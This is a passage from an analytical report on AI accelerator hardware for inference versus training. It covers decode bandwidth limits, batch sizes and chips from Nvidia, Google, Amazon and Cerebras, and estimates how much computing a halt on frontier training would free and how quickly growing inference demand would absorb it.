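But each user also needs a separate KV cache. With 8-bit numbers and conversations of 4,096 tokens, each cache takes 0.67 GB, so 456 of them would need 306 GB, which is more than the Rubin GPU's memory can hold even without the weights. The following figures are upper limits for one GPU. They include the arithmetic for attention but ignore software and networking delays.

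| Users | Tokens in each conversation | Data read for each new token | Time per token | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Peak arithmetic used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 71 GB | 3.7 ms | 272 | 272 | 0.2% |
| 64 | 4,096 | 113 GB | 5.9 ms | 170 | 10,900 | 9% |
| 256 | 4,096 | 242 GB | 12.6 ms | 79 | 20,300 | 18% |
| 10 | 131,072 | 285 GB | 14.8 ms | 67 | 670 | 2% |

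Serving 256 users at once instead of 64 raises total output by 87%, but each user's text arrives at less than half the speed. Serving one user gives the fastest answers but costs about 75 times as much per token as serving 256. With very long conversations, the GPU has room for only ten users, and the service is slow and expensive.

More memory would not fully solve this. Each extra user with a 4,096-token conversation adds 0.67 GB of reading and about 151 billion operations, so the intensity cannot exceed about 225 operations per byte at any batch size. This GPU could become limited by arithmetic only if conversations were shorter than about 950 tokens. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, finds that decode can become limited by arithmetic at large batch sizes. That is compatible with the Rubin example because the result depends on the model, the conversation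 length and the chip. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) also finds that larger batches use the hardware better but need much more memory, especially in models that don't share keys and values between heads.

Companies that sell inference therefore have to choose between cheap tokens and fast ones. *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (ServeTheHome, 2026) reports Google's observation that the price of inference rises quickly as latency falls. Nvidia's projections for its newest systems include service tiers from free to $150, presumably per million tokens. In an interview described in *Nvidia links AI factory economics to inference and efficiency* (Gayton, 2026), the Nvidia executive Ian Buck also treats low latency as a separate economic tier. Much other work can wait, such as rollouts for reinforcement learning, which a developer can generate in large batches because no customer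 is waiting for them.

### Fewer bits and separate machines

Storing each weight in fewer bits speeds up decode because the chip has less to read. With 4-bit weights, the 70-billion-weight model shrinks to about 35 GB. The Rubin GPU can read that in 1.8 milliseconds, which roughly doubles a single user's limit to 550 tokens per second. Patel and Singh describe GPTQ, a method that compresses finished models to three or four bits per weight with minimal loss of accuracy.

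Training is harder to do with so few bits, because many small updates have to add up without being rounded away. Developers use a mixture of precisions, and Google's engineers said at the Hot Chips conference that 4-bit arithmetic doesn't suit every calculation. Precision greatly affects the capacity of a freed training chip. A Rubin GPU is rated at 4 petaflops for 16-bit numbers, 17.5 for 8-bit and 35 for 4-bit. Nvidia also advertises 50 petaflops for 4-bit inference, but only with sparsity, which lets the chip skip some of the arithmetic. The 35 petaflops listed for 4-bit training is without sparsity, so the higher rating doesn't mean that the GPU does the same calculations faster when it is serving customers.

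Operators can also run prefill and decode on different machines. One group of chips processes the prompt and sends the resulting KV cache to another, which writes the answer. Long prompts then don't interrupt other users' answers, and the operator can choose a suitable batch size and type of chip for each phase. Sending the cache takes time, though not much for a short conversation. The Rubin GPU's network connection carries 0.45 TB/s in both directions combined. If half of that is available each way, the 0.67 GB cache takes about 3 milliseconds to send. A cache for 131,072 tokens would take nearly a tenth of a second.

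*LaMoSys3.5D* cites several systems of this kind, including Splitwise, which pairs Nvidia's H100 with the older A100. A company could similarly use GPUs from a cancelled training run for prefill, which they are well suited to, and buy specialised chips only for decode.

Decode can also be split between two kinds of chip. Each layer of a model consists of attention followed by a feed-forward network, a block of weights that processes each token separately. The technical blogger jianyuh explains in *Nvidia Inference* (2026) that larger batches help the feed-forward part much more than attention, because all users' tokens can go through the same feed-forward weights, whereas attention has to read a different cache for each user. An operator can keep the caches on GPUs with plenty of HBM and put the feed-forward weights on chips with less memory but much higher bandwidth.

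### General-purpose accelerators in late 2026

Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. Inference versions had generally been scaled-down training systems. Several newer chips break that pattern, but Nvidia's and Amazon's main products remain suitable for both training and inference.

Nvidia sells the Rubin GPU in a rack called Vera Rubin NVL72, which connects 72 of them to 36 of its Vera central processors. Each GPU can exchange 3 TB/s with the others over Nvidia's own links. The GPUs can therefore hold one model in a shared 20.7 TB of HBM, which makes the rack useful for decode with large models as well as for training. Nvidia projects that the rack will need a quarter as many GPUs to train a mixture-of-experts model as its Blackwell predecessor, the GB200 NVL72, and that inference will cost a tenth as much per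 token. Both figures are for favourable examples, and the inference figure applies to highly interactive use. According to Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, Amazon's cloud division finds smaller gains over the later Blackwell system, the GB300, with its Vera Rubin servers 2.5 times as fast at inference and almost twice as fast at training.

A 2026 deal is also good practical evidence that Nvidia's GPUs can move from training to inference. Anthropic agreed to take over all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, partly to serve Claude subscribers. According to Stratechery, the GPUs had originally been used for training. Anthropic expected to gain access to them within a month.

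Amazon's Trainium3 has 144 GB of HBM, 4.9 TB/s of bandwidth and 2.52 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic, according to Electronic Specifier's *Key features of AWS' new AI chip, Trainium3*. Its ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is 514 operations per byte, so it leaves less of its arithmetic capacity unused in decode than the Rubin GPU does, but it is much slower overall. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) describes a system for both training and inference that links up to 144 chips, for a total of 362 petaflops. Amazon launched Trainium as a training chip, but Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* (2025) reports that customers also use it heavily for inference.

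Trainium3 is also still used for training. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* (2026) reports a claim by the start-up Odyssey that it trained its latest model on the chip at 3.5 times the performance per dollar, but does not give the baseline. Amazon also promotes Trainium with results from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the research company SemiAnalysis that runs the same models on different processors. These results are better evidence than a data sheet, but Amazon chose which ones to present.

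Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, is also meant for both training and inference. Amazon promises ten times the 4-bit computing speed of Trainium3, five times the bandwidth and twice the memory. The chip would therefore be faster at both, but it would need even larger batches to use all its computing power.

### Google's separate chips

Google has gone further in designing separate chips. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, introduced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat writes that both can run various workloads but that specialisation makes them considerably more efficient.

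According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, the 8i, Google's inference chip, has a 20% lower peak speed than the 8t, its training chip, at 10.1 petaflops of 4-bit calculations instead of 12.6. But the 8i has a third more HBM, 32% more memory bandwidth and three times as much SRAM, the very fast memory on the chip itself. Ignoring the KV cache, the 8t needs a batch of about 480 users to keep its arithmetic units busy while it reads the weights, and the 8i needs about 290.

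Google changed the network even more. The 8t connects its chips in a three-dimensional grid called a torus, which suits the heavy data exchange in training, and up to 9,600 chips can work together in one superpod. The 8i uses a layout called Boardfly, in which a message reaches any other chip in at most 7 hops, compared with 16 on the torus. The 8i also has a circuit that combines results from several chips without sending them through the main memory. Boardfly links 1,152 chips, so an 8i group has only about a tenth of the peak arithmetic of an 8t superpod. A developer could train a model on 8i chips, but a frontier run would have to span many groups and would lose some of the speed for which Google built the 8t.

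The distinction between training and inference chips is less clear for reinforcement learning. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8i as optimised for inference and reinforcement learning, which makes sense because generating rollouts is mostly decode. If a halt banned large pre-training runs but allowed reinforcement learning, the 8i would still be used for reinforcement learning as well as customer requests.

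Google has since added the 8i Max, which has double the arithmetic, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of the 8i. It has also added the 8tx, mainly for confidential inference and small-scale training. In mid-November 2026, Google's cloud site still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon". The chips customers could already rent were the older Ironwood and Trillium, which Google sells for both training and inference.

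Microsoft presents its Maia 200 as an accelerator for inference, so a larger Maia fleet would help it serve models without adding much to its capacity for large training runs. ServeTheHome writes that Google is the only hyperscaler to make its own training chips, and that the others have developed only inference hardware and bought their training chips elsewhere. This fits Microsoft but overlooks Amazon's Trainium.

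### Chips for decode

The inference chips that differ most from training chips keep a model's weights in SRAM. SRAM is much faster than HBM but takes up space on the chip, so each chip can hold very little. Nvidia obtained such a design from the start-up Groq in December 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the technology and hire Groq's leading staff. *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) describes the deal as a purchase of assets.

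The Journal reported that Nvidia hurried the deal after OpenAI signed a $10 billion agreement with Cerebras, a rival maker of fast inference chips. Nvidia's customers were also complaining that its Grace Blackwell servers used too much energy and had too little memory to answer users quickly and efficiently. The deal also changed Nvidia's plans for prefill. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* explains that Nvidia had announced a prefill chip, the Rubin CPX, with cheaper memory than HBM. The company dropped it in favour of the Groq design.

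The resulting chip, the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), has about 500 MB of SRAM and no HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that a full rack of 256 chips, called LPX, has 128 GB of SRAM, 315 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic and a combined bandwidth of 40 petabytes per second. That bandwidth is about 2,000 times that of one Rubin GPU. The ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, P/B, is about 8 operations per byte, so in theory a batch of four users is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

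Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measured 3,431 output tokens per second from the LPX rack on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, with 100,000 tokens of context. The fastest public service produced 870. But the LPX rack handled one request at a time over a private connection, while the public services shared their hardware among many customers. The test shows how fast the rack can be for one user, but gives little information about its cost per token under normal load.

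At that speed, each token took about 290 microseconds. Reading 31 GB at the rack's full bandwidth would take less than one microsecond. Presumably, attention over the long context and passing results from chip to chip took up most of the time, since only the chips that hold the current layer can work on a single user's token. Once a designer removes the memory bottleneck, latency in the links between chips matters more.

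The LPU's main drawback is its limited memory capacity. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would need about 2,000 LPUs, or eight racks, to hold the weights in SRAM, while four Rubin GPUs have enough memory for them. Nvidia also lists 12 TB of DDR5 memory in each LPX rack, but that is far slower than the SRAM. Nvidia therefore recommends combining LPUs with Rubin GPUs. In one arrangement, which Nvidia calls attention-FFN disaggregation, the GPUs handle the attention and the LPUs handle the feed-forward part, and the two exchange results for every token.

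The LPU is not a realistic chip for training large models. Groq designed it to run models rather than train them, according to Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026). Training also requires storing several times as much data as the weights alone, and it takes about 14 LPUs to match the 8-bit arithmetic performance of one Rubin GPU. Demand for LPUs would still support some orders for training-capable chips, because the recommended systems include both. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a quarter of the data-centre capacity for coding applications would use Groq chips. The other three-quarters could presumably be GPUs.

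Amazon announced a similar division of labour in December 2026, with ordinary Trainium3 chips handling prefill and Trainium3SR chips handling decode. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) reports that the decode chip has no HBM and that a full system offers 41 petabytes per second of bandwidth. The system has 512 GB of SRAM, four times as much as an LPX rack. Amazon says that its own Ergo model generates more than 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. So far, customers can use the faster version only in a limited preview. Like the LPU, the decode chip is poorly suited to large training runs because it lacks HBM.

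Cerebras instead gets fast memory by making a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, which normally yields many separate chips. Its WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, over 6,000 times that of Nvidia's H100, according to Stratechery. Customers can train models on it, but Stratechery considers its links to other chips unimpressive, so much of its computing capacity and memory would sit idle in a large training run. The chips are also expensive to make. Even for inference, they lose much of their advantage once the weights and KV cache no longer fit in SRAM. Ma and Patterson note that both Cerebras and Groq eventually had to add external memory because language models outgrew their on-chip memory.

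These limits have not deterred large buyers. Cerebras has signed up OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division, and AMD plans to combine its own racks with Cerebras chips. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, argues that customers can change suppliers more easily for inference than for training because developers generally need CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming software, only to train models. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but Cerebras's deals with companies that already use Nvidia's chips give it some support.

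| Chip or system | Fast memory | Bandwidth | Batch that keeps arithmetic busy, ignoring the KV cache | Suitable for training large models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 288 GB HBM | 19.2 TB/s | About 456 | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB HBM | 4.9 TB/s | About 257 | Yes |
| Google TPU 8t | 216 GB HBM | 6.5 TB/s | About 480 | Yes, its main purpose |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB HBM | 8.6 TB/s | About 290 | Possible, but less efficient than the 8t |
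| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX rack | 128 GB SRAM | 40,000 TB/s | About 4 | No |
| Amazon Trainium3SR system | 512 GB SRAM | 41,000 TB/s | – | Unlikely; the SRAM chips are for decode |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | – | Possible, but weak links between chips |

Inference hardware could move further away from training hardware. Ma and Patterson propose high-bandwidth flash, which would stack flash memory the way HBM stacks ordinary memory chips and provide about ten times the capacity. Flash wears out with repeated rewriting. This is acceptable for inference, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, but training changes them at every step.

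Stratechery expects a large market for agents that work without anyone waiting for the answer. Their owners could accept slower chips with plenty of cheap memory, and might see little reason to pay for the fastest arithmetic, HBM and networking. Training would still need all three, so customers could spend heavily on these inference chips without making the next frontier run much cheaper.

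## How much computing would a halt free, and how fast would other uses absorb it?

A halt on only the largest training runs would probably free less than a tenth of a leading developer's computing, whereas a halt on all its research would free half or more. Most of the freed chips could run inference instead, so cloud companies would need fewer new ones for a time. That period might last a few weeks or several years, depending mainly on how fast the permitted uses grow and how many chips are already on order.

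### Orders depend on growth

Companies order accelerators to enlarge their stock and to replace the chips they retire. Over a year,

orders = stock wanted at the end − stock at the start + chips retired.

A large amount of inference requires a large stock of chips, but it doesn't by itself produce many orders. If usage stopped growing, chip owners would need to buy only replacements.

Suppose companies have 100 chips, retire 10 a year and want 50% more capacity each year. They order 60 chips, 50 for growth and 10 as replacements. If 20 of the 100 chips were training frontier models and a halt stops that work at the start of the year, the other uses still grow by 50%, from 80 chips to 120. The companies already have 100, so they order only 20 for growth and 10 as replacements. Orders fall from 60 to 30 even though inference grew by 50%. Of the 30 lost orders, 20 are replaced by the freed chips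 and 10 would have gone to growth in training.

The freed chips reduce orders only once. In the second year, the permitted uses grow from 120 chips to 180, and at the same retirement rate companies order 72, compared with 90 if there had been no halt. Faster growth makes the first-year fall smaller in percentage terms. If the number of chips companies wanted had been tripling every year, the halt would have cut first-year orders from 210 to 150, or by 29%. Economists call this link between orders and growth in demand the accelerator principle, a term unrelated to AI accelerator chips.

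Forecasts for the chip industry already assume a lot of growth. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to ship 15.8 million accelerators in 2026 and 26 million in 2027, according to UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. If we ignore replacements, the total number of chips buyers want would have to grow by 15.8 million in 2026 and by 26 million in 2027 to match that forecast. If it grew by 15.8 million in both years, shipments in 2027 would be 39% below the forecast.

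In November 2026, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of accelerator spending because of both slower growth and cheaper chips. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) lists slower growth in frontier laboratories' new annual revenue, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity. 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026) attributes the cut largely to cheaper chips, not to a collapse in volume. SemiAnalysis cut forecast spending for 2028 to 2030 by 28% to 41%, but cut the total area of silicon it expected to ship from 2026 to 2030 by only 17%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*.

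### How many chips the largest run needs

To convert a training run into chips, one divides its operations by the number that a chip usefully performs in a year:

chip-years = C / (r × 3.16 × 10^7).

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and an efficient training run might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, one H100 would perform about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year (3.16 × 10^7 seconds). Grok 4 would then have taken about 40,000 chip-years, or the use of 40,000 H100s for a year or 160,000 for three months.

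Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so a run of this size would use 2.3% of what that fleet could do in a year. The same run would use roughly 6% of a year's capacity at xAI, whose fleet was about a third as large.

Less efficient training would occupy more chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of peak speed on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and links. At 15%, the run would take 107,000 chip-years, or 6% of OpenAI's annual capacity. Reinforcement learning is less efficient than pre-training because it involves so much inference. Denain and Wu assume it achieves 5% to 20% of peak in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If half of the 5 × 10^26 operations were reinforcement learning at 5% of peak, and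 the other half ran at 40%, the total would be about 180,000 chip-years, or 10% of the fleet's annual capacity.

Newer training runs are probably larger, but so are the chip fleets. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run of 2.5 × 10^27 operations would take nearly 200,000 chip-years. If OpenAI's fleet had meanwhile quadrupled, as it did in 2025, the share of its computing used for a frontier run would have risen only from 2.3% to 2.8%.

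A halt that began in the middle of a run would free many more chips at first than these annual averages suggest. In its analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's training occupied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September. OpenAI's fleet was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at the start of that year and nearly 390,000 at the end. If the fleet grew at a steady rate, it was equivalent to about 200,000 in the summer, so this run used between a fifth and half of it. But OpenAI would have needed other work for those chips in the autumn anyway. A halt during the run would have freed them a few months earlier and cancelled whatever large run came next.

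A rough worldwide calculation also gives frontier training a small share of computing. Epoch AI extrapolated from models with public estimates and expected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, the first being xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. If all 30 took as many operations as Grok 4, their training would need about 1.2 million chip-years over roughly two years. That is equivalent to 600,000 chips running continuously, or 4% to 5% of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been running at the end of 2025. Many of the models would presumably take fewer operations, but laboratories also do large training runs for models they never release.

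### A halt on all research

Final training runs were a small part of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, the most recent year with a usable breakdown. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, including about $0.5 billion on the final runs for released models. Those runs produced GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, an early version of o3, the video generator Sora Turbo and some smaller models. With inference included, final runs used about 7% of all OpenAI's computing, and the rest of its research used about 66%.

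These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter of that year. Epoch AI also assumed that OpenAI spread the cost of some research computing over two years. The comparison uses money rather than operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments often leave chips idle while researchers fix errors or wait between jobs, so research probably performs fewer operations per dollar than a final run does. But money suits the question of a halt, because a halt would free a chip for all the hours its user had reserved, including the idle ones.

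The pattern was similar at two Chinese developers. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12.3% of research computing at Z.ai and, with video models included, 22.6% at MiniMax. They suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders, so final runs would take a larger share of their research computing, but three companies are too few to show whether this is so.

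Research used about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. If final training runs still took a tenth of that research share, they used about 5% of the total. A halt to frontier training alone would have freed that 5%, and perhaps the computing used for some large unreleased runs. A rule that allowed only inference for outside customers would have freed about half of the total. At Anthropic, the same inference-only rule would have freed about two-thirds in the first half of 2026.

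Even a halt on all frontier research would free a smaller share of the world's computing than of the developers' own. If the five largest frontier developers, which together have 6.1 million H100-equivalents, each used half of their computing for research, the halt would free about 3 million, or 19% to 25% of the world's operating capacity.

### Research below the threshold

Unless a halt covers all research, laboratories would have plenty of uses for their chips besides fine-tuning, distillation and smaller runs. Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales, tests of ideas before a final run, and the generation of synthetic data (text or other material that a model produces for training). They also include models that a company trains but never releases, though a halt might prohibit some of these.

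Other research would not have to expand much to use the chips freed by halting a few final training runs. At OpenAI in 2024, an 11% increase would have been enough. A limit on the size of each run might not reduce total training, since a developer could use the 40,000 chip-years of a Grok 4-sized run for five runs of just under 10^26 operations.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although it had previously used about 100 times as much for each whole-numbered generation as for the one before. Yet Epoch AI projected that the company's spending on research computing would nearly double in 2025, the year GPT-5 came out.

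Laboratories that could no longer enlarge their training runs might also use the freed chips for experiments, searching harder for better methods that can partly replace larger runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had found.

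But many experiments are worth doing only because a large run will follow. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, said developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before committing to a long and expensive run. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs after GPT-5, so some of the research in 2025 may have been preparation for them.

Suppose half of OpenAI's other research in 2024 was preparation for the final training runs and would have stopped with them. A halt would then have freed $2.75 billion of the company's $6.8 billion of computing, or 40%, compared with 7% if only the final runs had stopped. An estimate of how many chips a halt would free therefore depends more on whether the related experiments also stop than on the final runs themselves.

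Smaller developers could not quickly replace that much research. Under a fixed threshold, they could keep enlarging their runs until they reached it, and copying the leaders makes this cheaper. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to distil them into its own models. But MiniMax spent only $141 million on research computing in a recent twelve-month period and Z.ai spent $216 million, together about 7% of what OpenAI spent in 2024.

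Some permitted research would also reduce the need for chips. A laboratory might use 1,000 freed accelerators for distillation for a few months and afterwards need several thousand fewer to serve its customers. Whether it then bought fewer chips would depend on how much more its customers used the cheaper model.

### How long absorption would take

Let the stock of chips when the halt begins be 1, and let f be the share of it that the halt frees. The permitted uses initially occupy 1 − f. If their need for computing grows by a factor of g each year, they need (1 − f) × g^T after T years. They fill the whole stock when that equals 1, so

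T = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g).

The growth factor, g, has to allow for efficiency gains. If customers use six times as many tokens after a year, but each token takes half as much computing, g is 3. If they use only three times as many, g is 1.5.

| Share of computing freed | Time to absorb at g = 3 | Time to absorb at g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, a generous figure for the largest runs | 1 month | 3 months |
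| 50%, all research at OpenAI in 2025 | 8 months | 21 months |
| 66%, everything except outside users at Anthropic in early 2026 | 12 months | 32 months |

The higher growth rate matches the recent past. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and it found in a study of a possible shortage that global inference capacity was more than tripling each year. Companies installed that capacity while models were still improving. Demand might grow more slowly if models stopped improving, so the table also includes a growth rate of 1.5.

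A Grok 4-sized run would use 2.3% of OpenAI's fleet. If a halt freed that share, the permitted uses would absorb it in about a week at g = 3 and three weeks at g = 1.5. The times for a halt on all research are much longer, but they assume that each laboratory has to use its own spare chips. If laboratories could rent them to anyone, the share to absorb would be 19% to 25% of world capacity, which would take about two to three months at g = 3 or six to nine months at g = 1.5.

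Chips can move between companies fairly quickly, at least when demand is strong. Anthropic expected to take over Colossus 1 from SpaceX within a month. The site holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which equalled a quarter of all the computing Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and was more than seven times what the Grok 4 run needed, averaged over a year. Epoch AI says Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 may together cost Anthropic up to $15 billion a year.

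### Customers already waiting

Other uses would absorb the freed computing faster because some permitted users already want more chips than they can get. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in spring 2026 that the price of renting an H100 had risen about 30% since November, because customers who could not get newer chips were turning to older ones. In April, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said Trainium2 was nearly sold out. Nvidia still could not meet demand in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

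If a halt frees a fraction f of all computing, and permitted users want a fraction q more than they have, they will take all the freed chips immediately as long as (1 − f) × (1 + q) is at least 1. They would have to want about 11% more computing if f is 10%, and 100% more if f is 50%.

DIGITIMES' forecast of how new American export controls will affect Nvidia is a partial comparison for a halt. The firm estimates that Chinese customers provide 15% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre business, including smuggled chips, data centres that Chinese companies build abroad, and capacity they rent there. The new rules restrict those channels, and large customers such as Google are also switching to their own chips. Even so, DIGITIMES lowered its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 GPU shipments by only 500,000, or about 5%. One of its analysts said the cut was small because demand exceeds supply by enough that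 Nvidia can sell to other customers. This is only a forecast, and the controls may not stop all Chinese purchases.

A halt would eliminate part of the unmet demand for computing. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of the shortage and the higher rental prices, and both use much of their computing for research. If a laboratory is waiting for 100,000 chips and intends to train on half of them, a halt would remove 50,000 from the queue while also freeing chips already used for training. Published prices and sales figures do not show how much of the queue is for training.

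### Chips already on order

Deliveries would continue after a halt began, because companies order well ahead. If the chips already on order will multiply the stock by c, the permitted uses have to fill c instead of 1, and

T = ln(c/(1 − f)) / ln(g).

At the end of 2025, chips that had been sold but not yet installed would alone have made c about 1.25 to 1.7. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about half a year to get tens of thousands of GPUs, one to two years to get a large data centre, about two years to complete a major upgrade to a chip factory, and four to five years to get a new factory. These times can be much shorter, since xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

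If the stock was on course to triple each year, six months of orders would multiply it by 1.73 and a year's orders by 3. The times to absorb both the freed chips and the new ones would be:

| Share freed | c = 1.73, g = 3 | c = 1.73, g = 1.5 | c = 3, g = 3 | c = 3, g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 months | 19 months | 13 months | 36 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 37 months | 20 months | 53 months |
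| 66% | 18 months | 48 months | 24 months | 64 months |

The gap in new orders would be shorter than these times, because buyers would have to order again before the stock was fully used. If chips take a year to arrive, a company that will need more in 13 months has to order them next month. With growth still at 3, the gap is the same as if nothing had been on order, because companies had ordered those chips for growth that did happen.

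The outcome is very different if the halt slows growth to a factor of 1.5 a year. With a year's orders outstanding and 10% of the stock freed, companies would not need to order chips for 24 months, except as replacements. The freed chips account for only three of those months. The other 21 are due to orders that buyers had placed when they expected faster growth. A halt that slowed growth this much would therefore cause a long gap in orders even if it freed almost no computing.

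Commitments in the industry now extend several years ahead. By the end of October 2026, Nvidia had agreed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, including $203 billion for its next fiscal year, which begins in early 2027. Its latest quarterly revenue and gross margin imply production costs of about $117 billion a year. If component prices stayed the same, next year's commitments would support output about 74% above the current rate. But some of the money may only cover higher memory prices. The commitments also oblige Nvidia to pay its suppliers without obliging cloud companies to buy the chips. If those companies cancelled, Nvidia would have to sell the output to someone else, probably for less, or pay for capacity it couldn't use.

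The laboratories also have long commitments. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and expected to incur about half by the end of 2030. Under one contract, for up to $44.6 billion of Nvidia-based capacity from the cloud provider Nscale, Anthropic starts paying only as it accepts delivery. OpenAI also rents mostly on long contracts, according to Epoch AI. In a halt, both companies would have to put capacity partly intended for training to other uses, find other tenants for it, or pay to leave the contracts. Daniel Newman, the chief executive of Futurum Group, thinks the industry's plans for 2027 and most of 2028 are largely set, but that projects for 2029 and later are still open to negotiation.

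### Where the model fails

The formulas assume every freed chip can do the permitted work equally well. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but the speed of decode, the stage that generates text, usually depends on memory bandwidth. A Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100s by its 8-bit arithmetic but has only about 5.7 times an H100's bandwidth. A million H100-equivalents of freed Rubin GPUs would therefore generate less text than a million actual H100s.

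If a fraction u of the freed chips can serve customers at a reasonable cost, the usable stock is 1 − f + uf. If a halt frees half of all chips, half of those are usable, and nothing is on order, the permitted uses would fill the usable stock in about four months at g = 3 or twelve at g = 1.5, compared with eight and 21 months in the first table. New orders would return sooner, even though a quarter of the old stock was idle or used for research. Cloud companies might also order chips such as Nvidia's LPU before the old GPUs were fully used, because customers who pay for very fast answers can't get them from GPUs.

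Retiring old chips also shortens the gap. If a halt freed half the stock of chips and permitted uses grew by 50% a year, those uses would absorb the freed chips in about 21 months. If owners also retired 10% of their chips each year, it would take about 16 months. Owners might retire old chips sooner where electricity is scarce, since newer ones do more computing per watt.

A constant growth factor also leaves out abrupt changes in how people use the models. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025, running a model similar to Kimi K2.6. The fortyfold range comes from differences in the length of requests. If many customers moved from short conversations to agents that read whole codebases, they could occupy a large number of freed chips without receiving more tokens than before. Better ways of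 storing or shortening long contexts would reduce the number of chips needed to generate the same number of tokens.

The most serious omission is price. Freed chips would lower rents, and lower rents would attract work that had not been worth the cost, so the chips might be busy again sooner than the tables suggest. But orders for new chips need not recover as soon. Suppose a cloud company must earn $2 an hour per H100-equivalent to justify buying more, and freed chips push the rent down to $1.50. Even if every existing chip were busy, the company would have no reason to order more until rents rose or new chips became cheaper.

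## Would demand for inference keep growing without new frontier models?

The gap in chip orders after a halt would depend mainly on how fast the permitted uses grew. Demand for inference would probably keep growing for at least a year, because most businesses still do very little with the models they have, but the rate is harder to predict. In the autumn of 2026, American companies used many more tokens each month but hardly spent more on them, even though developers were still releasing new models.

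The computing that customers need in a year is the product of four factors:

C = U × K × N × c.

U is the number of users, K the number of tasks each user gives to a model, N the number of tokens per task, and c the computing per token. Better models affect inference demand only through these four factors. A more reliable model attracts new users, can do tasks that the previous one could not, and can work longer without human intervention. If it is larger, it also needs more computing per token.

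Suppose that over a year the number of users rises by 20%, tasks per user by 30% and tokens per task by 60%. Customers then use 2.5 times as many tokens. If the computing needed per token falls by 40% over the same year, total computing rises by only 50%.

### More users, or more tokens for each

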